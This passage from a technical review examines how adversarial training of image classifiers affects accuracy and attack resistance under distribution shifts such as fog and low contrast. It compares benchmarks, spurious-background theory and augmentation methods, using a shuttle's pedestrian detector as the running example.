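| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 61.6 → 60.4 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 11.4 → 8.9 | 32.8 → 50.7 |
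| Swin-B | 83.4 → 76.8 | 72.3 → 64.5 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 35.8 → 13.1 | 46.6 → 53.5 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ObjectNet in all 14 architectures for which the benchmark has both standard and adversarially trained versions, and roughly halves it for ResNet-50. But the adversarially trained networks do about as well on ObjectNet as standard networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. For example, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet scores 13.0% on ObjectNet, while VGG-19, an older standard network with 72.2% on ImageNet, scores 13.4%. Relative robustness is therefore clearly negative, and effective robustness is close to zero.

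ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so the standard ResNet-50 scores only 0.1%, and the rise to 2.6% with adversarial training means very little. Adversarial training lowers ConvNext-L's score from 41.3% to 14.1%. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-A climbs very steeply once a model is better than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures, so a small loss of ordinary accuracy produces a large drop there. The adversarially trained ConvNext-L still beats the standard ResNet-152, which has the same ordinary accuracy and scores 6.4%.

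Adversarial training usually helps on only one of the four datasets, ImageNet-R, where it raises accuracy in 13 of the 14 architectures. Taori and colleagues also found one model, trained with projected gradient descent and a denoising component, that had positive effective robustness (22.7%) and relative robustness (5.7%) on ImageNet-R. Liu and colleagues attribute such gains to a greater reliance on shape, which a cartoon preserves better than texture, but add that this reliance doesn't carry over to new viewpoints or uncommon objects. ObjectNet is more relevant to a shuttle than ImageNet-R, because a shuttle has little need to recognise pedestrians in paintings.

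Plain vision transformers are the exception in ARES-Bench. Adversarial training raises their average over all ten test sets, from 35.8% to 39.1% for ViT-B. Liu and colleagues suspect that the attacks act as extra training data, which this architecture needs in large amounts. The gain comes mainly from drawings and pictures with altered textures, and ViT-B's score on ObjectNet still falls slightly.

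Smaller budgets have smaller effects, both harmful and helpful. Kireev and colleagues chose budgets for accuracy on simulated corruptions, then tested their ImageNet-100 networks on the matching classes of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was 5.9% with standard training, 5.0% with ℓ∞ training and 5.5% with ℓ2 training, differences small enough to be chance. All three networks scored 33.2% on ImageNet-R. The gain on drawings therefore seems to need a budget large enough to also lower accuracy on ordinary images.

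### Why an ℓ2 attack makes backgrounds useful

A model can also make mistakes in a new place because it has learned to use the surroundings. If nearly all the pedestrians in the shuttle's training pictures stand on pavements or crossings, the pavement helps to predict "pedestrian" without determining the label. Such a feature is called spurious, while features that do determine the label, such as body shape, are called core features.

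One might expect adversarial training to discourage such shortcuts, and some researchers have blamed vulnerability to attack on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues argue that the training can have the opposite effect, starting with a linear model that predicts a number Y from a list of features X:

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

Here ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by the true weights θ*, and W is random noise. The true weights are zero on the spurious features, although those features correlate with the core ones. With ordinary training on unlimited data, the model learns θ* and so ignores the spurious features.

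Now let an attacker change the features by some δ whose size in the ℓp norm is at most ε. For a model with weights θ, the attacker can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and can always push it in the direction that makes the error worse. The attacked error is therefore

|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q

For features and noise with Gaussian distributions, squaring this and taking the average gives the adversarial loss:

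L(θ) = (1 − 2/π) σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary error. Training has to balance a small ordinary error against a small ‖θ‖_q. Against an ℓ2 attack, q is 2 and ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weights. Against an ℓ∞ attack, q is 1 and ‖θ‖_q is the sum of their absolute values.

If a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in training, a model with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one makes the same predictions on training data as a model with 0.5 on each. The length of the weight vector is 1 in the first model and about 0.71 in the second, so spreading the weight reduces the damage from an ℓ2 attack by 29%. An ℓ∞ attack does the same damage to both models because the weights sum to 1 in each.

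The reason is that an ℓ2 attacker has one perturbation budget to share among all the features. The attacker can use all of it on the core feature if the model relies on that feature alone, but has to divide it if the model also uses the spurious one. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so a model that uses more features doesn't weaken the attack on any of them. Real spurious features match the core ones only most of the time, so using them raises the ordinary error, but a larger ε makes that increase more worthwhile.

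ℓ∞ training can still favour a spurious feature if the feature is large in scale. Suppose the spurious feature always has three times the value of the core one. A weight of one third on it then gives the same prediction, and an attacker who changes it by ε moves the prediction by only ε/3. A boldly painted crossing behind a pedestrian in dull clothes might be a feature of this kind.

Moayeri and colleagues checked the argument numerically with two core and three spurious features. Larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets increased the share of squared weight on the spurious features, but larger ℓ∞ budgets did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When they changed the correlations at random, performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models that used only the core ones. Core and spurious features are separate parts of the input in this setting, but the researchers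 acknowledge that they can overlap in real pictures, as when an object's colour is the spurious feature.

### Tests with swapped backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on photographs by comparing 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models with standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks. The 20 models used the same two architectures, each trained once at each of five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets.

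On simulated corruptions, the ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was roughly the same for all the models. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to noise and blur degrading object and background alike, which leaves the correlation between them intact. Gavrikov and Keuper's figures for ResNet-50s with the same budgets and clean accuracies show the same pattern. The ratio stays between 54% and 57% from standard training up to an ℓ2 budget of 5. These results are consistent with the losses in fog, because Moayeri and colleagues left the weather corruptions out of their test and Gavrikov and Keuper's figures are averages.

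On ObjectNet, by contrast, the adversarially trained models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than the standard ones. Moayeri and colleagues infer that broken background correlations hurt adversarially trained models more. The ARES-Bench figures make this doubtful, because weak standard models also keep a smaller share than strong ones. Among standard models, VGG-13 keeps 15% of its ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet and ConvNext-L keeps 32%. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, which alter how the object itself looks.

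Swapping backgrounds is a more direct test. ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. One version takes each background from another picture of the same class, and the other takes it from a picture chosen at random. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste look, so the drop in accuracy from the same-class version to the random one measures how much a model depends on the background to identify the class.

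Replacing same-class backgrounds with random ones reduced accuracy more in nine of the ten ℓ2-trained models and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained models than in the standard models. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of the accuracy it had with same-class backgrounds, and a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

That is nearly twice the loss, but it comes from the largest ℓ2 budget, which also lowered the network's clean accuracy by about 20 points. A standard network with equally low clean accuracy might also depend more on backgrounds, but the study didn't include one for comparison. The effect grew fairly steadily with the budget, so it isn't limited to the model trained with the largest one.

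Results on Waterbirds are similar. The dataset consists of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and in 95% of the training pictures the scene matches the type of bird. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network's features and trained only a final layer to tell land birds from water birds. All ten ℓ2-trained models and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained models had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched scenes than the standard models did.

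They also added noise to either the object or its background and compared how much accuracy fell. On a task with ten broad classes, training with larger ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budgets made models less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, only ℓ2 training did so consistently. The researchers conjecture that backgrounds are a smaller-scale feature when there are 1,000 classes, because a small change can make a background suit another class. This would fit their theory of ℓ∞ training, but they did not measure the scale of the background features.

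Another of their experiments shows how a spurious feature can improve results on a security test. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures red or green according to class and trained standard networks on them. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks withstood attacks on test pictures with the same tints. Accuracy under attack improved by up to four times as much as clean accuracy. An attack test on pictures from the shuttle's existing route could likewise give good results partly because the backgrounds are familiar.

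The engineers can check for the problem by scoring the model on pedestrians in unusual places, such as a car park or the middle of the carriageway, separately from those on pavements and crossings. If the gap between the two scores grows after retraining, the model probably depends more on the surroundings than it did before.

### When ℓ∞ training reduces reliance on spurious features

On ImageNet-9, half of the ℓ∞-trained models depended no more on backgrounds than the standard ones did. In some further tests with WideResNet-50, a wider version of the same architecture, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce that dependence. Moayeri and colleagues note that their theory can't explain a reduction, because their linear model already doesn't use the spurious features after ordinary training.

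Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, start from a model in which ordinary training does use the spurious feature. Each example has one of two labels and two noisy features. The core feature always points towards the right label, though noise can hide it. The spurious feature points towards the right label in a share ζ of the training examples. Each feature also has a separability,

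m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

where μ is the feature's average for one label and Σ is the covariance of its noise. A feature with a higher m is easier to tell apart from its opposite.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the weights do, so the researchers replaced it with a two-stage procedure. They fitted a classifier to clean data, used it once to perturb the data, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compared both classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

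When the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core one and nearly always matched the label, perturbations in either norm lowered accuracy on the balanced test data, which is consistent with Moayeri and colleagues' findings. But ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the training data were only moderately biased, or when the bias was strong but the core feature was easier to separate.

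A rough calculation makes these conditions plausible. Suppose the core and spurious features both have a strength of 1, and the spurious one agrees with the label in 70% of examples. Its average contribution is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, against 1 for the core feature. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.3 and 0.9. This reduces the spurious feature's contribution by a quarter and the core feature's by a tenth, so a classifier fitted to the perturbed data will rely relatively more on the core feature. If the spurious feature has a strength of 2 and agrees with the label 95% of the time, its contribution starts at 1.8. The same attack then removes a larger proportion of the core feature's contribution, and the classifier relies relatively more on the spurious feature.

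The evidence for this reply is theory and synthetic data. Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions with linear classifiers on two artificial features, and adversarial training that recomputed the attack at every step gave the same pattern. Their calculations used a very small perturbation budget, 0.01, for features with strengths between 0.5 and 3. They did not test photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a pedestrian and a pavement are for a deep network. The theory might explain why ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds in Moayeri and colleagues' tests, but no one has checked whether those cases meet its conditions.

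Both papers support using ℓ∞ rather than ℓ2 training for the shuttle where backgrounds are a concern, but the engineers would still need to test both models on local recordings.

### Field data

Most of the collections above contain web photographs, posed household objects or pasted pictures, whereas *WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of shifts from practical applications. It does not settle whether any single training method can do well on all of these shifts. One of its datasets, iWildCam, has more than 300,000 photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras. According to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), camera angle, light, background and vegetation vary between locations. Moving a shuttle to a new district would bring similar changes.

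*DAFT* (2022) compares training methods, including TRADES, on iWildCam for five sizes of ResNet. TRADES is the variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the model's predictions under attack.

| Accuracy at new locations (%) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.9 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 50.9 | 56.1 |
| Adversarial training | 41.2 | 42.3 | 45.4 | 47.6 | 51.2 |
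| TRADES | 42.7 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 53.0 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 3 to 5 points at every model size. TRADES lowers it less, and the drop for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 is within the reported uncertainty. These are drops in relative robustness. Measuring effective robustness would also require each model's accuracy at familiar locations and a trend line from many standard models, so the table can't show whether the adversarially trained networks are especially weak at new locations.

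*DAFT* proposes training a network to imitate adversarially fine-tuned ones. This method did better than standard training at every size and reached 57.2% with ResNet-50. Adversarial training may therefore be useful for new locations even when the adversarially trained network itself does worse there.

Recent tests of adversarial training on WILDS are hard to find, but pre-training seems to matter more on these datasets. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that a pre-trained ResNet-50 scored 66.8% on iWildCam, while one trained from scratch scored 53.4%. On satellite photographs that differ by region and year, pre-training raised accuracy from 28.6% to 49.8%. This fits the main positive finding of Taori and colleagues, that training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention to improve robustness on several natural shifts, though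 not in every case. The networks in the *DAFT* comparison had no ImageNet pre-training, so their losses may be a poor guide to what a shuttle company would see if it adversarially fine-tuned a large pre-trained model.

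## Whether resistance to attack survives a change of conditions

The shuttle's security team measured the retrained model's resistance to attack on images from clear days. An attacker could also alter the camera image in fog, so the company needs to know whether the model resists attack there too. This is separate from the model's accuracy in fog when nobody attacks it.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured both for 706 models. Two of its CIFAR-10 models show how much the results can differ. The shifted images are either corrupted or from a different dataset, and the attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

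| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy (%), ordinary → shifted pictures | Robust accuracy (%), ordinary → shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The most attack-resistant model on ordinary pictures | 93.3 → 76.0 | 70.8 → 44.5 |
| A model from Kireev and colleagues, built to withstand corruptions | 94.8 → 80.4 | 0.2 → 0.1 |

The first model resists most attacks on ordinary pictures but fewer than half on shifted ones. The second model is more accurate than the first on shifted pictures, but almost every attack on it succeeds.

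Part of the drop in robust accuracy comes from the drop in accuracy without an attack, because any picture that the model already gets wrong also counts as a failure under attack. Dividing robust accuracy by accuracy removes this effect and gives the share of correctly classified pictures that the model still gets right under attack. For the first model, this share is 76% on ordinary pictures and 59% on shifted ones. For the strongest ImageNet model, a large transformer from Liu and colleagues, it falls from 76% to 51%. A shift therefore causes new errors and also makes the remaining correct answers easier to overturn.

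### What the benchmark tests

RobustBench attacks models only on ordinary test images. Li and colleagues also attack them on shifted images, with the norm and budget used in each model's training. Nearly all the models fall into three settings: 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts: the 15 standard corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Each model is tested on 19 of them, the 15 corruptions and the four natural shifts for its dataset. The four natural shifts for ImageNet are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

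Six further tests keep the ordinary pictures but change the attack. One raises the budget, one switches to the other norm, and four make changes that neither norm limits, such as shifting the colours or slightly warping the picture.

To make so many tests practical, the researchers used an attack about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, the standard strong attack. Results from the two usually agreed to within half a percentage point, but the researchers checked this only on ordinary pictures. If the faster attack is weaker on foggy pictures, the true losses there are larger than the reported ones.

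### The average losses are in percentage points

In their introduction, Li and colleagues report that robustness falls on average by 18%, 31% and 24% in the three settings. These figures are percentage points, so a drop in robust accuracy from 60% to 42% counts as 18%, although the model has lost 30% of its original robust accuracy.

The headline figures also match the average of two separate results, and only one of them concerns changed conditions.

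| Average loss of robust accuracy (points) | Changed pictures | Changed attack | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 24 |

The first column is the relevant one for the shuttle's question. The 31% for ℓ2 training comes mostly from unfamiliar attacks. The 24% for ImageNet slightly understates the effect of changing the pictures.

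Li and colleagues also report that the most robust models lose the most robustness. Averaged over both kinds of change, the top CIFAR-10 model loses 30 percentage points of robust accuracy, and the lowest-ranked adversarially trained model they list loses 18. These losses are almost the same proportion of each model's original robust accuracy (43% and 42%), so I wouldn't read this as a reason to prefer a less robust model.

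### Predicting robustness under shift

Robust accuracy on ordinary pictures predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones very well. For CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ training, the best-fitting line is

R_shifted = 0.71 × R_ordinary − 5.2

where both quantities are percentages and R_shifted gives natural shifts and corruptions equal weight. The line accounts for 99% of the variation between models (an R² of 0.99). On ImageNet the slope is only 0.49, so a gain of 10 points on ordinary pictures comes with a gain of about 5 on shifted ones.

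Standard models show a similar relation for accuracy, but the OODRobustBench project page argues that this did not establish the relation for robustness, since accuracy and robustness often trade off. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images barely predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones (R² of 0.12 with ℓ∞ training and 0.04 with ℓ2).

Extending the lines to a hypothetical model that resists every attack on ordinary pictures gives a predicted ceiling for robust accuracy under dataset shift of 66% on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ training, 71% on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 training, and 43% on ImageNet. The published version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), concludes that high robustness under shift will require new methods. The exact ceilings are less reliable than this conclusion, because the best ImageNet model in the collection reaches only 60% robust accuracy on ordinary pictures and the line is extrapolated beyond that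 point.

### Resistance to attack in fog and at low contrast

Fog and low contrast are again among the worst conditions. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ training, the average model loses 30 points of robust accuracy in fog and 32 at low contrast, compared with 8 to 12 in the three kinds of noise. Each condition has its own line, which the table uses to calculate the expected result for a model with 60% robust accuracy on ordinary pictures, about the best available on ImageNet.

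| Expected robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 60 | 60 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 49 |
| Snow | 49 | 25 |
| Defocus blur | 48 | 16 |
| Gaussian noise | 45 | 32 |
| Frost | 42 | 27 |
| Motion blur | 41 | 20 |
| Fog | 22 | 4 |
| Contrast | 18 | 6 |

A leading ImageNet model resists attacks on 60% of ordinary pictures but only about 4% of foggy ones. Judging by the corresponding line for accuracy, such a model still classifies roughly a quarter of foggy pictures correctly without an attack, so an attack would overturn most of those correct answers. Better training on ordinary pictures hardly helps, because the slope for fog on ImageNet is about 0.1.

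For contrast, at least, some of the loss follows from simple algebra. Lowering the contrast of a picture X to a fraction c gives m + c(X − m), where m is the average pixel value. If an attacker then adds a change δ, the result is

m + c(X − m) + δ = m + c(X + δ/c − m)

The right-hand side is the low-contrast version of a picture already changed by δ/c. This holds m fixed and ignores the limits on pixel values. At two thirds of the original contrast, an attack of 8/255 is equivalent to one of 12/255 on the full-contrast picture. According to the benchmark, CIFAR-10 models with 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 have about 40% at 12/255. Even a model that could restore the contrast perfectly would therefore lose about 20 points, and could regain them only by learning to resist larger attacks. Fog also reduces contrast, so the same reasoning probably partly applies.

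Like the benchmark, the algebra assumes that the attacker changes the image after fog has faded it. This fits an attacker with access to the camera feed. But someone who puts a patterned sticker on a road sign changes the scene itself, so fog would fade the sticker too. The benchmark figures may be too pessimistic for that kind of attack.

### Exceptions to the trend

The lines are least reliable for some of the conditions that matter most here. When Li and colleagues kept only the CIFAR-10 models whose accuracy and robust accuracy add up to at least 140, R² with ℓ∞ training fell from 0.97 to 0.68 for fog, from 0.92 to 0.35 for contrast, and from 0.86 to 0.32 for Gaussian noise. R² normally falls somewhat when the models being compared are more alike. Li and colleagues also point out that the strongest models come from many groups and were trained in more varied ways. A company choosing between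 strong models can't rely on the line to predict which will resist attacks better in fog.

Under Gaussian noise, models lost an average of 9 points of robust accuracy, but one lost 46, falling from 61% on ordinary images to about 15%. Three other models trained with the same published method had no such problem, and this model's results on ordinary images did not stand out. Models trained with either of two automatic data augmentation methods, AutoAugment and IDBH, also had unusually large losses under noise. The cause is unknown.

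### Methods that beat the trend

Li and colleagues take effective robustness, a measure from Taori and colleagues, and adapt it to attacks by replacing accuracy with robust accuracy. The table gives the adapted measure for four training methods that stood out.

| Method | What it does | Changed pictures (points) | Changed attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | Makes the model compare only the directions of its features, ignoring their size | −0.7 | +16.2 |
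| MMA | Pushes the decision boundary as far as possible from each training picture | 0.0 | +10.7 |
| Adaptive smoothing | Blends a standard model with an adversarially trained one | −1.0 | +9.4 |
| Variation regularisation | Penalises differences between the features of altered copies of a picture | +1.5 | +6.6 |

The large gains are all against unfamiliar attacks. Under changed conditions, only variation regularisation clearly beats the trend, by 1.5 points, and its accuracy on ordinary images is 73%, compared with 87% for the baseline. The vision transformer ViT-B also gains about 1.5 points on ImageNet, as does a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10 with TrivialAugment, a different data augmentation method.

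A method can still be useful without exceeding the trend. Adding synthetic training pictures raised one large network's robust accuracy from 57% to 66% on ordinary pictures and from 36% to 43% on shifted ones, almost exactly along the trend line. For photographs in fog, though, the line is so flat that a similar gain on ordinary pictures would raise robust accuracy in fog very little.

### Fine-tuned vision transformers

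Most of the CIFAR-10 models in the benchmark are convolutional networks, but developers now often fine-tune a large pretrained transformer instead. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) compares three ways of adversarially fine-tuning ViT-B, which has 85 million weights, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Full adversarial training updates every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added modules, which here contain 4.7 million. The researchers' own method, SAFT, updates 3.1 million of the original weights. It first runs one pass of adversarial training and records how large the gradient is for each weight. It then selects the 5% with the largest gradients among the weights it searches, and trains only those:

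θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L)

Here η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights θ, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask m is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for a frozen one.

The researchers then attacked the models with 20 steps of projected gradient descent on pictures from shifted test sets. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. The CINIC-10 pictures come from ImageNet but show the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The sets marked C contain pictures corrupted at the highest severity.

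| Accuracy / robust accuracy (%) | Full | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 / 43.6 | 79.5 / 41.6 | 82.6 / 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 72.8 / 25.1 | 66.5 / 27.1 | 70.0 / 28.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 60.6 / 22.5 | 56.8 / 23.3 | 59.1 / 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 69.6 / 25.2 | 65.5 / 26.8 | 68.3 / 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1 / 24.4 | 60.8 / 22.3 | 62.6 / 24.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 43.8 / 11.4 | 41.8 / 11.4 | 43.8 / 12.5 |
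| TinyImageNet | 58.8 / 18.6 | 55.5 / 6.7 | 54.4 / 18.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 19.5 / 2.6 | 17.0 / 0.9 | 17.7 / 2.8 |

Full adversarial training resists attacks better than LoRA by 2 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but it does worse by 1 to 2 points on all three shifted versions. Picking the more resistant model on ordinary pictures would therefore give the one that is easier to attack under every shift tested. Full training is still more accurate than LoRA when there is no attack.

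SAFT has the highest robust accuracy on every shifted set, by up to 3 points over full training, but when there is no attack it is never more accurate than full training. The researchers suggest that updating few weights prevents the model from fitting the training attacks too closely. LoRA's smaller losses on CIFAR-10 would fit that explanation, but its robust accuracy falls sharply on TinyImageNet. The comparison under shift covers only ViT-B. On two other transformers, SAFT had slightly lower robust accuracy than full training on ordinary pictures, so its lead under shift may not extend to them.

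The older trend also seems to hold for a newer way of training. The line that Li and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 predicts 27% for full training, 26% for LoRA and 28% for SAFT, all within about 2 points of the measured values. The match is only approximate because the attacks differ.

All three methods lose much of their resistance to attack when images are corrupted. They lose between 36% and 42% of their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and full training loses 86% on Tiny-ImageNet-C.

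All three methods also reduce accuracy on corrupted images without an attack. The network's accuracy, averaged over every severity of CIFAR-10-C, was 86.8% before adversarial fine-tuning. It fell to 76.2% after full training, 74.0% after SAFT and 70.7% after LoRA. Wang, Ding and Wang do not give separate results for fog or contrast.

### What a test on clear images leaves out

The shuttle's operational design domain includes light fog, so a security result from clear images does not by itself cover the whole domain. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) found a similar gap in detectors of AI-made pictures, whose robustness on clean laboratory images substantially overestimates their performance under realistic sharing conditions.

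The engineers would need to repeat the attacks on recordings from each condition in the domain. To simulate an attacker who can alter the camera feed, they should add the attacker's changes to images that already contain the fog. They should also count successful attacks separately from pedestrians that the model misses without an attack, because the two failures may need different remedies.

Even a full set of such tests would leave a gap if it used only the attack from training, because an attacker can use a different attack and wait for conditions such as fog. Li and colleagues tested familiar attacks on shifted pictures and unfamiliar attacks on ordinary ones, but never an unfamiliar attack on a shifted picture. Their results don't rule out that the loss of robustness from the shift and the loss from the unfamiliar attack could add up.

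## Training methods that reduce the losses

The shuttle company wants a model that resists attacks and still finds pedestrians in fog. Researchers have proposed many ways to make image models more robust to corruptions, some built on adversarial training and others meant to replace it. For each method, the company needs to know how it changes accuracy in fog and at low contrast, how it changes average accuracy over all corruptions, and how much resistance to a strong attack remains. Few papers report all three for the same model. Several methods recover most of the accuracy lost in fog and at low contrast, but mostly in models trained with a small perturbation budget or none.

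### More varied training pictures

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. Training on a single kind of change, such as Gaussian noise, improves accuracy on similar corruptions but can reduce it on others, so an obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of change. AutoAugment applies a mixture of ordinary image operations that a search algorithm selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, because the benchmark tests those directly, and compared the resulting model with their other CIFAR-10 models.

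| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Pixelation is the only corruption on which AutoAugment does worse than standard training. On ImageNet, with the corruptions generated in memory, AutoAugment raised accuracy from 57.2% to 65.3% in fog and from 44.5% to 56.6% at low contrast.

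For each corruption, Yin and colleagues also trained a network on the other corruptions they could generate and tested it on the one left out. These networks scored 90.6% in fog, hardly better than standard training, and 90.2% at low contrast. AutoAugment did better on both without using any of the benchmark's corruptions. But some of its remaining operations change a picture's tones, so part of its gain on contrast may come from training on something similar. Kireev and colleagues cite work by Mintun and colleagues suggesting that the most effective augmentations look like the test corruptions.

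Yin and colleagues warn that the AutoAugment model is more sensitive than the standard model to some spatial frequencies, but they do not report attacking it.

AugMix, as Saikia and colleagues describe it, applies several random sequences of the same operations to a picture, blends the results with random weights, and blends that mixture with the original. An optional consistency term penalises the model for giving different predictions for the original and its altered versions.

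In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) tested AugMix against fog, low contrast and adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised their ResNet-50's accuracy from 83.0% to 92.8% in fog, from 71.4% to 94.0% at low contrast, and from 70.6% to 87.7% on average. But under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5, the usual budget, the AugMix-trained model classified only 0.1% of pictures correctly.

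Adversarial noise training, proposed by Rusak and colleagues, lies between augmentation and adversarial training. A small network learns to generate noise that raises the classifier's loss, while the classifier learns to withstand that noise. The noise is random, so the generator controls its distribution but can't tailor it to a particular image. In tests by Kireev and colleagues on ImageNet-100, this method raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 57.7%, whereas the best ℓ2 adversarial training reached 48.4%. Some of the gain comes from overlap between the test corruptions and the generated noise, which has a Gaussian component. The published results don't include separate figures for fog or a pixel attack on the model.

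### Measuring changes by how different pictures look

An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget treats a picture as a list of numbers. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many of those numbers a lot, although a person would hardly notice. Perceptual adversarial training instead limits the attack with a distance that depends on a network's internal response to the two pictures:

d(x, x′)² = Σ α_l ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x′)‖₂²

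Here φ_l(x) is the output of layer l for picture x, and α_l is that layer's weight. This distance is called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Kireev and colleagues found that it tracks a standard model's errors better than the ℓ2 distance does on blur, weather and digital corruptions, but not on noise.

Finding the worst-case image within an LPIPS budget is slow because checking the budget requires running a neural network. Kireev and colleagues use a shortcut they call relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT).

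1. Run the training picture through the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and the outputs of several layers.
2. Scale each gradient to the length allowed for its layer.
3. Run the picture through again, adding the scaled gradients at those layers.
4. Update the weights to lower the resulting loss.

The method is only an approximation because the changes inside the network need not correspond to any real picture. But it is faster than an earlier perceptual method, taking 1.8 hours to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.4 for the earlier method and 0.8 for standard training.

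RLAT alone does not fix the accuracy losses on fog and low contrast. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 84.1%, slightly above the 83.4% of ℓ2 training, but it scored 76.7% on fog and 62.6% on low contrast, compared with 88.5% and 76.4% for the standard model.

Adding RLAT to AugMix raised the average from 86.6% to 88.5%. With AugMix's consistency term, the average rose from 88.6% to 89.6%. On ImageNet-100, adding RLAT raised the average by about two points both with and without the consistency term, but with the term, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 88.4% to 87.1%. Kireev and colleagues don't give separate results for fog in these combinations, so it is unclear whether RLAT reduces AugMix's gain on fog.

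These combinations were also tuned for corruptions, with small perturbation budgets. The Kireev model that failed against almost every attack in Li and colleagues' benchmark was probably one of the two combinations of AugMix and RLAT, since it had the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as both of them.

Larger perceptual budgets give more resistance, but the losses return. Laidlaw and colleagues developed perceptual adversarial training to resist unfamiliar attacks, and Calian and colleagues later obtained detailed results for the Laidlaw models. The perceptual model below is the more accurate of two.

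| Accuracy (%) | Standard | ℓ∞ adversarial training | Perceptual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.8 | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| Fog | 89.5 | 67.1 | 66.5 |
| Contrast | 84.0 | 52.1 | 61.2 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.2 | 79.3 | 76.5 |

Training with a perceptual budget improves accuracy on contrast changes by 9 points over ℓ∞ training, despite lower clean accuracy, but gives no improvement on fog. Calian and colleagues report that the best perceptual model classifies 28.7% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255.

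### Separate normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network on a steady scale. For each channel, such a layer computes

(z − μ) / σ

where z is an incoming value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel. A learned scale and shift follow. During training the layer takes μ and σ from the current batch, and for later use it stores a running average of them.

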